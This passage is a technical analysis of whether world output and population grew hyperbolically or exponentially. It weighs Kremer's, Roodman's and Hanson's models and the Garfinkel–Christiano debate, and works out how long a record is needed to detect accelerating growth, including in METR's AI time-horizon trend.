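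These weights favour the periods with the worst data, which Kremer defends by arguing that the absolute error is what matters. An estimate of prehistoric growth may be off by a large multiple, but the true rate was so close to zero that the error in percentage points is still tiny. He checked this by regressing his squared residuals on the reciprocal of the gap and on the date. The squared residuals varied with the gap about as expected, and the date made no detectable difference.

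Random errors in the levels also tend to hide acceleration in this regression. If a population estimate is too low for some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so a low level is paired with a high growth rate, which pulls the slope down. This argument applies only if the errors are independent, which they are not if an author drew a rising curve and read the missing figures off it.

To estimate B instead of assuming that it equals 1, Kremer fitted

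g = c + K·P^B

where P is population and c and K are constants. He used nonlinear least squares, in which a computer searches for the values of c, K and B that make the squared errors smallest. With the weights, B came out at 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Leaving out the 1970s and 1980s, when population growth was slowing, raised it to 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The two unweighted versions gave 0.91 and 1.43. Kremer warned that quite different exponents fit almost equally well, so readers should take the estimates "with a grain of salt".

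Correlation between neighbouring residuals is another reason for caution. Kremer reports Durbin–Watson statistics of about 0.86 and 0.89 for the two weighted fits. The statistic is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike, so these values correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.55. By Kirchner's figures, a correlation of this size makes the true standard error nearly double the conventional one. Doubling the standard errors would leave B well above zero, but it would no longer be clear whether B was nearer 0.8 or 1.3.

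### Letting shocks feed into later growth

A growth-rate regression assumes that each error affects only one period, which cannot be true if growth depends on size. A disaster that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so the economy falls even further below the size it would otherwise have reached.

Suppose output follows a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, but a plague destroys 30% of output in 1350. The growth rate g falls to 0.7^0.55, or 0.82, of its previous value. The time left until the singularity is 1/(B·g), so it rises from 697 years to 848. The singularity moves to about 2198, and output reaches every level above its pre-plague one about 150 years later than it would have.

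Roodman uses this effect to show that Kremer's error term contradicts itself. Suppose the regression is exactly right for five-year periods, so that growth over five years is s·y₀^B plus a random error e₁. (Leave out the constant for simplicity.) Growth over the next five years is s·y₅^B plus e₂. But y₅ already contains e₁, so growth over the full decade is

s·y₀^B + e₁ + s·y₅^B + e₂

and e₁ enters twice, once directly and once through y₅. When Kremer's data have a ten-year gap, his regression instead uses the level at the start of the decade plus a single error of the ordinary kind. Both descriptions cannot be true at once, and in Kremer's data the gaps range from ten years to 700,000. Even a series with equal gaps has the problem, since shocks also feed into growth within each gap. Good luck speeds up growth, so the true distribution of outcomes has a longer upper tail than an ordinary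 error term allows.

Kremer acknowledges part of this, noting that his weights are only approximately right because a shock in one period affects growth in the next. In an earlier version of the paper, he also worked out what the formula predicts over uneven gaps when there are no shocks, and he got similar results.

Roodman's solution, in a paper he wrote in 2020 and posted on arXiv in May 2026, is a stochastic diffusion: a growth equation with a random shock at every instant. It reads

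dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where dY is the change in output over a tiny interval dt. The term with s is the familiar feedback from size to growth. The term with δ is a steady proportional gain or loss, such as depreciation. The last term is the random part: dW is a fresh shock with an average of zero, and σ sets how large the shocks are. Adding up the instants gives the distribution of output after ten years or a thousand, so one set of assumptions covers every gap.

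Most equations like this have no exact solution, but Roodman chose the random term so that this one does. Without shocks, y^(−B) falls steadily to zero. With them, Y^(−B) fluctuates randomly as it falls, following a process that economists already use to model interest rates, and there is a formula for its distribution at any later time. However, B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the strength of the feedback, and Roodman warns that this could give a wrong estimate of how random economic history has been.

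He estimates s, B, δ and σ by maximum likelihood. Given trial values for all four and output of $741 billion in 1820, the formula gives a probability distribution for output in 1870. He calculates how likely the recorded figure, $1,128 billion, is under that distribution. He does the same for every other pair of neighbouring dates, takes the logarithms of these likelihoods, weights them for data quality and adds them up. The estimates are the four values that maximise this total. A longer gap between dates gives a wider distribution, so he doesn't need to weight observations by their gaps.

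Roodman tested both estimators on artificial histories that he generated from the diffusion with a true B of 0.552 and sampled with the same relative spacing as the real data. Kremer's kind of regression had a bias of only 0.02, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136. Maximum likelihood had almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05. It was expected to do better because the histories came from the model it assumes. The comparison shows how much precision maximum likelihood gains if the diffusion is correct, but does not test whether the diffusion is correct.

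### The preferred estimate

Roodman fitted several versions of the GWP series and mildly prefers the one that starts in 10,000 BCE and keeps one observation a decade after 1950, plus 2019. An earlier start would include the time before language, when ideas may have spread differently. He uses ten-year spacing because the diffusion model assumes that growth depends only on the current level of output. Annual data may violate this assumption, because output may swing around a trend, so that slow growth tends to follow a high year. That would bias the estimate of B downward, and the estimate is lower with annual data, at 0.43.

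The preferred series has 36 dates, which give 35 steps. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and δ is indistinguishable from zero.

| Data | Method | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP, 7 dates | Levels, with t_c fixed at 2047 | 0.60 | 0.04 (too small) |
| GWP, 7 dates | Growth rate on level, in logs | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| GWP, 36 dates | Roodman's diffusion | 0.55 | 0.05 |
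| Population to 1990 | Kremer's weighted regression | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Population to 2019 | Roodman's diffusion | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The methods agree fairly well on GWP, but for population Roodman's B is about half of Kremer's. The bias of 0.02 in the simulations is far too small to explain this. But Kremer's sample also starts 990,000 years earlier and ends before most of the recent slowdown in population growth. The model may also be wrong for population. Roodman considers it less suitable there because it leaves out the economic causes of population growth.

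In the fitted model, output starting from its 2019 level reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. The median has a standard error of 8 years, so Roodman's 95% range extends 16 years either side. The chance that output never reaches infinity is about 10^−69. These figures allow for random shocks, and the range allows for imprecise estimates, but none of them allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

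Starting from output in 10,000 BCE, the same fit gives a median singularity date of 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. Of twenty histories Roodman simulated, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. Early luck has a huge effect on the date over such a long time. The 2047 estimate is much tighter mainly because it starts from the high level that output had already reached.

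Roodman's model projects from the level of output in 2019, not from the growth rate at the time. Putting that level and his estimates into s·y^B gives underlying growth of about 7% a year, but output in his data grew by about 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3.5%, the 1/(B·g) rule would put the singularity around 2071. The model attributes the slow decade to chance and predicts that growth will return to the rate that fits the economy's size.

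### The test against a constant growth rate

To test for exponential growth, Roodman refits the model with s set to zero, which removes the feedback from size and leaves a constant average growth rate with random shocks. He uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare how well the two versions fit the data. The test statistic is twice the difference between their log likelihoods. If growth were exponential, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 61.7, so the test rejects exponential growth. Kremer's straight-line regression also rejects it, with a slope about twenty standard errors above zero.

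Almost any method would reject constant growth on a record this long. An exponential from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019 grows by 0.089% a year and doubles every 776 years, but actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Over the longer record that AI Impacts examined, growth rates range over five orders of magnitude. It is already obvious from these figures that growth was not constant, so a formal rejection adds little.

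The rejection also does not establish that growth followed a smooth hyperbola. Suppose size has no effect on growth, and output grows by 0.052% a year from 10,000 BCE until 1820 and by 2.3% a year afterward. This history matches Roodman's figures for 10,000 BCE, 1820 and 2019. The six-row regression, run on it with the same dates as before, gives a B of about 0.39 because output and growth are both higher after 1820. The standard error is 0.27 with six rows, and more rows from the same history would make the estimate look more precise even though the true feedback is zero. In the real data, Roodman's own goodness-of-fit checks find runs of errors that his smooth model does not explain.

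Growth might also have risen with the date rather than with population size. Kremer found that the calendar year itself explains almost none of the variation in population growth. But for some parameter values, an exponential function of the year leaves population with no explanatory power. If growth depended on the year in this way, population would follow a double exponential rather than a hyperbola. The regression alone doesn't settle which explanation is right, but Kremer objects to this one because few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over the period, whereas there is a theory of why population would affect growth.

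Kremer therefore looked for evidence that could separate the effect of population size from that of the date. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If technological progress depended only on the date, these regions should have had similar technology when Europeans arrived. If it depended on the number of people, the larger regions should have been ahead. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

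This supports an effect of size, but the comparison covers only a handful of places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. The numbers fit less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer has to assume that population speeds up growth more than six times as strongly as he estimates in his regressions. Even then, his model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with his estimate of 0.36 for the actual density.

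## Working out how long a record the test needs

Most records are far shorter than twelve thousand years, and over a short period a hyperbola is so close to an exponential that ordinary errors hide the difference. A researcher can estimate how long a record must be to tell the two apart from the growth rate g, the scale exponent B and the size of the errors.

### How far the curve bends

Under the growth equation, a 1% rise in y raises the growth rate by B%, and y itself rises by g a year. The growth rate therefore climbs by B·g² a year. At g = 2% and B = 0.5, that is 0.02 percentage points a year. If t counts years from some date and a is the value of ln y on that date, then nearby

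ln y ≈ a + g·t + (B·g²/2)·t²

An exponential has only the first two terms, so a test for acceleration has to show that the third is above zero.

Put t = 0 in the middle of a record of length T. The best straight line absorbs g·t and also the average of the t² term. Over the record t² averages T²/12, but at either end it is T²/4, which is T²/6 higher. Multiplying T²/6 by B·g²/2 gives the height of the curve above the line at its two ends:

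B·(gT)²/12

In the middle, the curve runs half that far below the line.

The next table uses B = 0.5 and growth of 2% a year at the middle of the record. The gaps are in logs, so 0.01 is about 1%. The last two columns use the exact hyperbola instead of the approximation.

| Record length (years) | Doublings (gT/ln 2) | Gap at each end, by the formula | Exact gap at the start | Exact gap at the end |
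|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.240 |

With 25 years of data, an economist is looking for a bend of about 1%. Doubling the record length makes the bend four times as large.

The approximation fails as B·g·T nears 2. The singularity comes a time 1/(B·g) after the middle of the record, so when B·g·T equals 2, the record ends on the singularity date, where the true gap is infinite. For the 100-year record, B·g·T is 1, and the formula already understates the gap at the end of the record by about 30%.

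In the formula, g and T appear only as the product gT, which is ln 2 times the number of doublings. If D is the number of doublings, the gap is about 0.04·B·D². At B = 0.5, one doubling produces a gap of 0.02 and three doublings produce a gap of 0.18, however long they take. Three doublings take 104 years at 2% annual growth and more than 4,000 years at 0.05%. METR's time horizon, at its long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, doubles three times in 19 months.

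### Two kinds of error

Suppose first that the curve is smooth and the only errors are mistakes in measuring it, each independent of the others. With n evenly spaced observations and errors of typical size σ, the standard error of the coefficient on t² is about

13.4σ/(√n·T²)

The 13.4 is the square root of 180, which comes from how much t² varies around its best-fitting straight line. The coefficient is B·g²/2. For g = 2%, B = 0.5 and errors of 3% in each annual figure, the coefficient reaches twice its standard error after about 36 years of data. Monthly figures with equally large independent errors would reduce this to 22 years.

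Those lengths are too short for an economy, because the effects of shocks last. Suppose instead that each year's growth rate has its own shock of typical size σ, and that these shocks accumulate in the level of output.

The simplest test is then to compare average growth in the two halves of the record. The midpoints of the halves are T/2 years apart, so growth should be higher in the second half by B·g²·T/2. Each half averages T/2 yearly shocks, which leaves the difference between them with a standard error of 2σ/√T. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

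B·g²·T^1.5/(4σ)

For a record of a given length, the ratio does not depend on the number of observations, because average growth over each half depends only on the levels at the start and end of that half. Regressing each year's growth on the date makes better use of the data, but it raises the ratio by only 15%, and quarterly or daily data do not help there either.

Roodman's estimates for world output roughly follow this pattern. Switching from ten-year to annual data after 1950 adds about sixty observations but lowers the standard error of B only from 0.049 to 0.042.

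### Worked record lengths

The table shows how many years it takes to reach a ratio of 2. The required record is shorter for the exact hyperbola, because its growth accelerates more towards the end than the approximation's does.

| Growth at mid-record | B | Yearly shock σ | Years needed, by the formula | Years needed, exact curve | Doublings in the exact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 3% | 113 | 102 | 3.3 |
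| 2% | 0.5 | 1% | 54 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 1 | 3% | 71 | 61 | 2.1 |
| 3.5% | 0.5 | 3% | 54 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1% | 7,400 | 5,900 | 5.4 |

An economy growing at a modern pace needs about a century of data, almost three times as long as the calculation with independent errors gave. At a pre-industrial 0.05% a year, the formula gives more than 7,000 years, even though the shocks are only a third as large. B·g·T is 1.86 there, close to the limit, so the exact curve's 5,900 years is the better figure. Over those 5,900 years, growth would rise from 0.03% to 0.19%.

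The years needed vary by a factor of more than a hundred, but the doublings only by a factor of about three. Rearranging the formula for a ratio of 2 explains why:

gT = (8/B)^(2/3)·(σ²/g)^(1/3)

If growth is eight times slower and σ is the same, the test needs only twice as many doublings. Each doubling takes eight times as long, though, so the record must cover sixteen times as many years.

A ratio of 2 is a modest standard because the expected acceleration is then only two standard errors. In about half of all such histories, the estimate would fall below that threshold by chance. Detecting the acceleration four times out of five requires a ratio of about 2.8, which raises the length of record needed from 102 years to 122. These figures leave out the effect of each shock on later growth, which Roodman's diffusion includes.

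### Steady American growth

The same comparison of halves also works for real historical periods. Each row below shows how visible the acceleration would be if growth had followed the hyperbola with B = 0.5 that matches the total growth on record. The yearly shocks are again assumptions.

| Record | Years | Doublings | Yearly shock σ | Growth in first half, if B = 0.5 | Growth in second half, if B = 0.5 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
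|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output, 1–1500 | 1,499 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.5 |
| World output, 1950–2019 | 69 | 3.8 | 3% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.2 |
| US income per person, 1820–2019 | 199 | 4.9 | 3% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.0 |

World output doubled too few times over fifteen premodern centuries for the data to reveal acceleration of this strength, even if every figure were exact. The 69 years after 1950 contain twice as many doublings, which is enough. On the matching hyperbola, world growth would have reached about 8% a year by 2019. Actual growth in the last decade of the record was about 3.5%, slightly below the average for the whole period.

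The American record is also long enough, and it too shows no sign of the predicted acceleration. US income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, which Roodman describes as remarkably steady. With B = 0.5 and the same total growth, the rate would have climbed from 0.8% in 1820 to 4.5% in 2019. (If depressions and wars make the typical yearly shock 5% instead of 3%, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the evidence is weaker.)

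This doesn't necessarily contradict the long-run pattern directly. The growth equation describes a system whose growth is driven by its own size, but the United States also imports ideas from everywhere else. Roodman also considers his model less suitable for ratios such as income per person, because the economy reinvests its total output, not its output per head.

But switching to total US output makes the mismatch worse. Annual population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person kept growing at 1.7%, growth in total output slowed from about 4.6% to 2.4% while the economy became far larger.

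Income per person looks exponential over two centuries but strongly super-exponential over twelve millennia. Roodman fitted his diffusion model to income per person in France since 10,000 BCE, using France as a proxy for the world's most advanced economies, and estimated a B of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.26. The fit is poor. The record includes the long stagnation before modern growth, but in the median history simulated from the fitted model, income explodes by 6600 BCE.

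Roodman leaves open whether the recent steady growth is a century-scale departure from accelerating growth or the start of a slowdown. He points out that theory explains acceleration more easily than a constant rate. Charles Jones had proposed that steady population growth causes steady income growth, but American population growth fell fourfold while income growth barely changed.

World output doubled 8.9 times between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and 6.6 times from then until 2019. The last two centuries therefore contain 43% of the doublings in the record, even though they make up less than 2% of the time.

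### What a longer record costs

If growth depends only on size and B is constant, a longer record is always better, because the signal grows in proportion to the record's length T and the noise from accumulated shocks shrinks as 1/√T.

Measurement error complicates this, because extending an economic record means adding older and less accurate figures. If the levels at the start, middle and end of a record have independent errors of size m in logs, they add an error of 4.9·m/T to the comparison of halves. For world output between 1 and 1500, errors of a factor of 1.5 would add 0.13 percentage points, five times the 0.026-point acceleration to be detected over those centuries.

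A longer record also raises the chance that the process itself has changed. Roodman faced this problem when he extended his series by 990,000 years, back to 1,000,000 BCE. The extension makes the record more than eighty times as long in years but adds only three observations and five doublings. With ten-year data after 1950, it reduces the standard error of B only from 0.049 to 0.041.

The extended fit also implies that civilisation was unlikely to arise. In the version with annual data after 1950, an economy starting at the level of 1,000,000 BCE has a 97.8% chance of never exploding. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point, and only one escaped decay. In his preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, the chance of never exploding is less than one in a billion. Humanity may have been extremely lucky. Roodman thinks the model is surely incomplete, and he doubts that the same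 parameters can hold before and after language evolved.

A change of this kind adds noise, and it can also make a shift between two steady growth rates look like feedback from size in a regression, as in the earlier example of a single change in 1820. Extending the record to include the change makes the apparent feedback more statistically significant, but doesn't make smooth acceleration any more likely. Starting the record after the change avoids this error, but often leaves too few doublings for a test.

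### A long record in doublings and a short one in years

METR's series of AI time horizons begins at about 2 seconds, for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. The rise from 2 seconds to 27 hours is almost the same, proportionally, as the rise in world output since 10,000 BCE.

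| | World output | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First value | $1.6 billion (10,000 BCE) | About 2 seconds (2019) |
| Last value | $73.6 trillion (2019) | Up to 27 hours (2026) |
| Total rise | 46,000-fold | 49,000-fold |
| Doublings | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| Span | 12,000 years | Under 8 years |
| Average doubling time | 776 years | 6 months |

The AI figure is rough because its two ends come from different sets of tasks. METR (2026) says it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's time horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. The total, however, would be 17.6 doublings at 0.5 seconds and 15.0 at 3 seconds.

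The AI record spans 15.6 doublings, which makes strong feedback easy to test. With B = 0.5, the growth rate would have risen more than 200-fold over that record. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models released since 2024, so the growth rate has roughly doubled. Over 15.6 doublings, that corresponds to a B of only about 0.06. It remains unclear whether the AI trend bends gently and, if it does, whether the bend is smooth. Testing this depends more on the number of independent observations than on the number of doublings.

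METR has few data points. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fitted the trend to 12 frontier models and used a two-parameter exponential, partly because curves with more parameters would probably overfit. The January 2026 update re-estimated 14 models and carried over three older results, for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are the only points before 2023. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, had data on 26 models.

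The errors in these 26 models' time horizons are not independent, because METR tests the models on largely the same tasks. If the human completion times for those tasks are all too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, but the slope hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

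An error that varies with task length is more serious because it can create or hide a bend. METR's updated suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. According to the January 2026 note on the method's limitations, a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Fithian found another such distortion. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are little harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models pass through the range between them easily. That range covers 3.9 doublings, a quarter of the record.

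A test for curvature also depends heavily on the first and last points, which are especially uncertain in METR's data. Moving GPT-2 from 3 seconds to 0.5 changes the average pace over the whole record by a third of a doubling a year, and the difference in pace between the two halves by twice as much. At the other end of the record, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours on the same task suite unreliable.

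Luck also affects the progress itself. Suppose, as an illustration, that it adds or removes one doubling in a typical year. The record averages two doublings a year over 7.75 years, so the difference in pace between its two halves has a standard error of 2/√7.75, or 0.72 doublings a year. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the pace would have to rise from 1.3 doublings a year in the first half to 2.7 in the second. That would cut the doubling time from about nine months to a little over four. Testing more models each year would reduce the measurement error but not the variation due to luck.

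The choice between a long and a recent record has already affected forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a median of 24 because recent growth might have been faster. After the Opus 4.6 estimate, she called her forecasts much too conservative, though a single noisy point at the end of the series was a weak reason to abandon her median. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on different tasks, which is close to that median.

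The AI record also covers few eras. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures were best fit by separate trends for models trained to reason at length before answering and models without that training. Reasoning models began to appear in 2024. Epoch AI found no acceleration in the fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML coding benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before the change and warned that the test had little power. The formulas above support this warning. If a record has T₁ years before a change and T₂ years after it, the standard error of the difference in growth is σ·√(1/T₁ + 1/T₂). With one year on one side, the standard error stays above σ however long the other side is.

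A single change in pace, even if measured perfectly, could be either a step between two exponentials or part of a smooth acceleration. More doublings within the present era would give a more precise growth rate for that era but wouldn't show which of the two the change was. World output data since 10,000 BCE include two such changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so by this count they provide only one more case than eight years of AI data.

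## Testing smooth acceleration against a few separate jumps

Constant growth over the past twelve thousand years is easy to rule out. A more serious rival to the hyperbola is a history of two or three long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, joined by fast transitions. Both explain why growth is much faster now than in antiquity, but only under the hyperbola does growth also speed up within each era.

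### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted his sum of exponentials to a modified version of De Long's series, with 54 data points from two million BCE to 2000. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized squared errors in logs. Four exponentials fit well, and three fit visibly worse.

One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry. He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

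(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. The switch to the larger mode is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is close to zero. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution form. Hanson needed only three modes when he used it.

| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Largest from | Doubling time in the blend | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
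| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear label | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The estimate of *a* is 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. Hanson finds these estimates plausible, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while farming and industry complemented each other.

Hanson prefers the blend, but its industrial transition is so gradual that it is hardly a jump. The growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and industry's weight takes from about 1806 to 2234 to rise from 10% to 90%. The formula implies growth of 1.1% a year in 1800, 2.5% in 1900, 5.0% in 2000 and 7.7% in 2100, approaching a ceiling of 11%. Growth therefore accelerates smoothly over the two centuries with the best data. The formula also overstates recent growth; output in Roodman's series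 grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which adds about 0.7 points a year to the growth in Hanson's data, explains only part of the gap.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the blend, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These numbers would make sense as average squared errors in logs, in which case the typical gap is about 13% for the exponentials and 32% for the hyperbola. They cannot be percentage gaps in output. De Long's figures imply output fell about 9% between 1000 and 1300, while an exponential that doubles every 860 years rises 27%, so the curve must miss by at least 17% at one of those dates.

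### A one-off rise in growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel offers an alternative that needs only one change, around the Industrial Revolution. To look for earlier acceleration, he fitted an equation like Kremer's to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one data point at a time. The scale exponent B did not become significantly greater than zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

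When he weighted each growth rate by the length of its interval, B was above zero for most end dates. But that result depended on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which roughly covers the start of farming. Without it, the acceleration again disappeared until about the Industrial Revolution.

This is weak evidence for a jump. An interval that reaches 0.5 is consistent with strong acceleration, and Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, is only just outside it. Garfinkel himself puts little weight on the result because the data are poor.

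Garfinkel leans towards a jump mostly for reasons other than the growth figures. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with similar technology and perhaps thirty times as many people, made very little technical progress. If growth depended mainly on the number of people having ideas, China would have been the more likely place for it to start. Institutions can also hold growth far below its potential. He notes that South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history. And before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and this loosely limited production.

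The separate-jumps account doesn't require steady exponential growth within each era. If long-run growth wasn't hyperbolic, Garfinkel thinks the most likely history is that growth within each era was messy but stayed under a rough limit.

Christiano objected that a model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that it fits the data after 1500 terribly. In Roodman's figures, growth rose gradually rather than switching suddenly from one steady rate to another. It was 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 3.8% from 1950 to 2019.

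Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look like the sum of two exponentials. The figures for these centuries are still partly guesses, and maize and potatoes from the Americas gave the Old World a boost that may never recur. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because very little data could count against it if a transition can last for centuries and take any shape.

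Christiano's other objection was that people take the idea of two jumps seriously only because they grew up hearing about two revolutions. If the old population figures are too close to guesswork to use, so is this folklore. Garfinkel called the point fair but replied that historians' accounts draw on much more than GDP estimates. He listed seven ways in which farming economies differed from industrial ones, including energy, transport, education and law. Christiano thought a long list made a jump less likely, because seven causes that vary independently would produce gradual change, so someone has to explain why they all changed together.

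They were closer on other points. Christiano saw a good reason for a jump at the start of farming. Total food is what people find plus what they farm, and growth changes once the farmed part becomes large. He also provisionally accepted that the data cannot show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. But he thought that without those data people should move back towards their prior view, which for him was continuous acceleration with a lot of noise. He thought a difference of a few centuries between Britain and China was well within that noise.

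Roodman's first complaint was that Garfinkel spent much of the document testing whether B equals 1, when he should have tested whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed that the second question was more important and that he had mixed the two. The distinction affects his result, since his data up to 1700 are inconsistent with a B of 1 but not with a B of 0.4.

Roodman also argued that nobody can judge a model that includes no assumptions about how its errors behave. If the error term is unrestricted, any curve fits any data, and he gave the Manhattan skyline as an example. If the errors are assumed to be independent, many misses in a row in the same direction indicate that the curve is wrong.

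Garfinkel pointed out that a single jump in growth would also produce a B above zero. Roodman defended Kremer by replying that Garfinkel's example ignored the errors, which Kremer had checked. This defence only partly succeeds, because Kremer's errors were correlated too.

### Where the smooth curve misses

Roodman could test his model against the data because it has an explicit error process. For each date, he used the fitted diffusion to predict a distribution for output from its value at the previous date, then recorded the percentile where actual output fell. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be independent of the one before.

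His preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, with a p-value of 0.489, but he warns that 35 observations may be too few for the test to detect a problem. It fails the test for independence, with a p-value of 0.007. The versions with annual data after 1950 fail both.

The next table shows where the errors come from. Its fitted column starts from recorded output at the beginning of each period and follows Roodman's estimated growth equation without shocks or depreciation.

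| Period | Recorded growth per year | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 7.1% |

Growth was faster than the fitted curve for most of the time between 1820 and 1980 and has been slower since. The fitted growth rate quadruples between the 1950s and the 2010s, while the recorded rate falls by about a quarter. In Roodman's test, the percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall with every observation from 1960 on.

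These fits use data up to 2019, so they already include the events being tested. Roodman therefore ran a rolling test, refitting the model for each date using only earlier observations. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predicted distribution. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the previous high result. The last four percentiles, from 1990 to 2019, were all low. If the percentiles were independent and evenly spread, three in a row above the 90th would occur among his 14 dates only about 1% of the time.

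A smooth curve fitted to a step makes this kind of error. It is too low just after the step and too high later, because it keeps rising after the data have levelled off. But slow-moving shocks around a smooth trend could produce the same error. Christiano noted that a stagnant doubling is likely to be followed by another, whereas Roodman's diffusion model treats them as independent. The failed test therefore rules out Roodman's combination of smooth feedback and independent shocks, but not smooth feedback itself.

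There may also have been a break in the opposite direction. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that the feedback from output through population to new ideas broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. On this account, growth accelerated smoothly for millennia and then stopped accelerating. This fits the low values at the end of Roodman's series well but doesn't explain the high ones in the nineteenth century.

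Roodman wrote in the discussion that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic", and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. In his essay, he says that the high values strongly suggest a break in the nineteenth century. But he knows of no simple theory of episodes, meaning a simple set of equations in which the current state of the economy produces the next episode. Hanson's sum does not provide one, since all its modes exist from the start.

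### A fair comparison

The six growth rates from the earlier regression are enough to show how much the comparison depends on counting parameters. Each model below predicts the logarithm of the growth rate, and I let the jumps fall anywhere.

| Model | Parameters | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 1 | 17.4 |
| Growth depends on size | 2 | 3.8 |
| One jump, in 1820 | 3 | 3.6 |
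| Two jumps, in 1000 and 1820 | 5 | 0.6 |

The smooth curve and the single jump fit almost equally well, but the jump needs an extra parameter for its date. A model with two jumps appears to fit far better, but it uses five parameters for six observations and places one jump in the year 1000, which isn't known as a turning point on the scale of the start of farming or industrialization.

A standard way to charge for parameters is the Bayesian information criterion:

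−2·ln L + k·ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the lowest total wins. Each of Hanson's models has eight parameters for the curve, and a hyperbola has three. With 54 observations, the five extra parameters cost 5·ln 54, or about 20 points. If his reported errors are average squared errors, the better fit gains 54·ln(10/1.8), or about 93 points, so the exponentials win easily.

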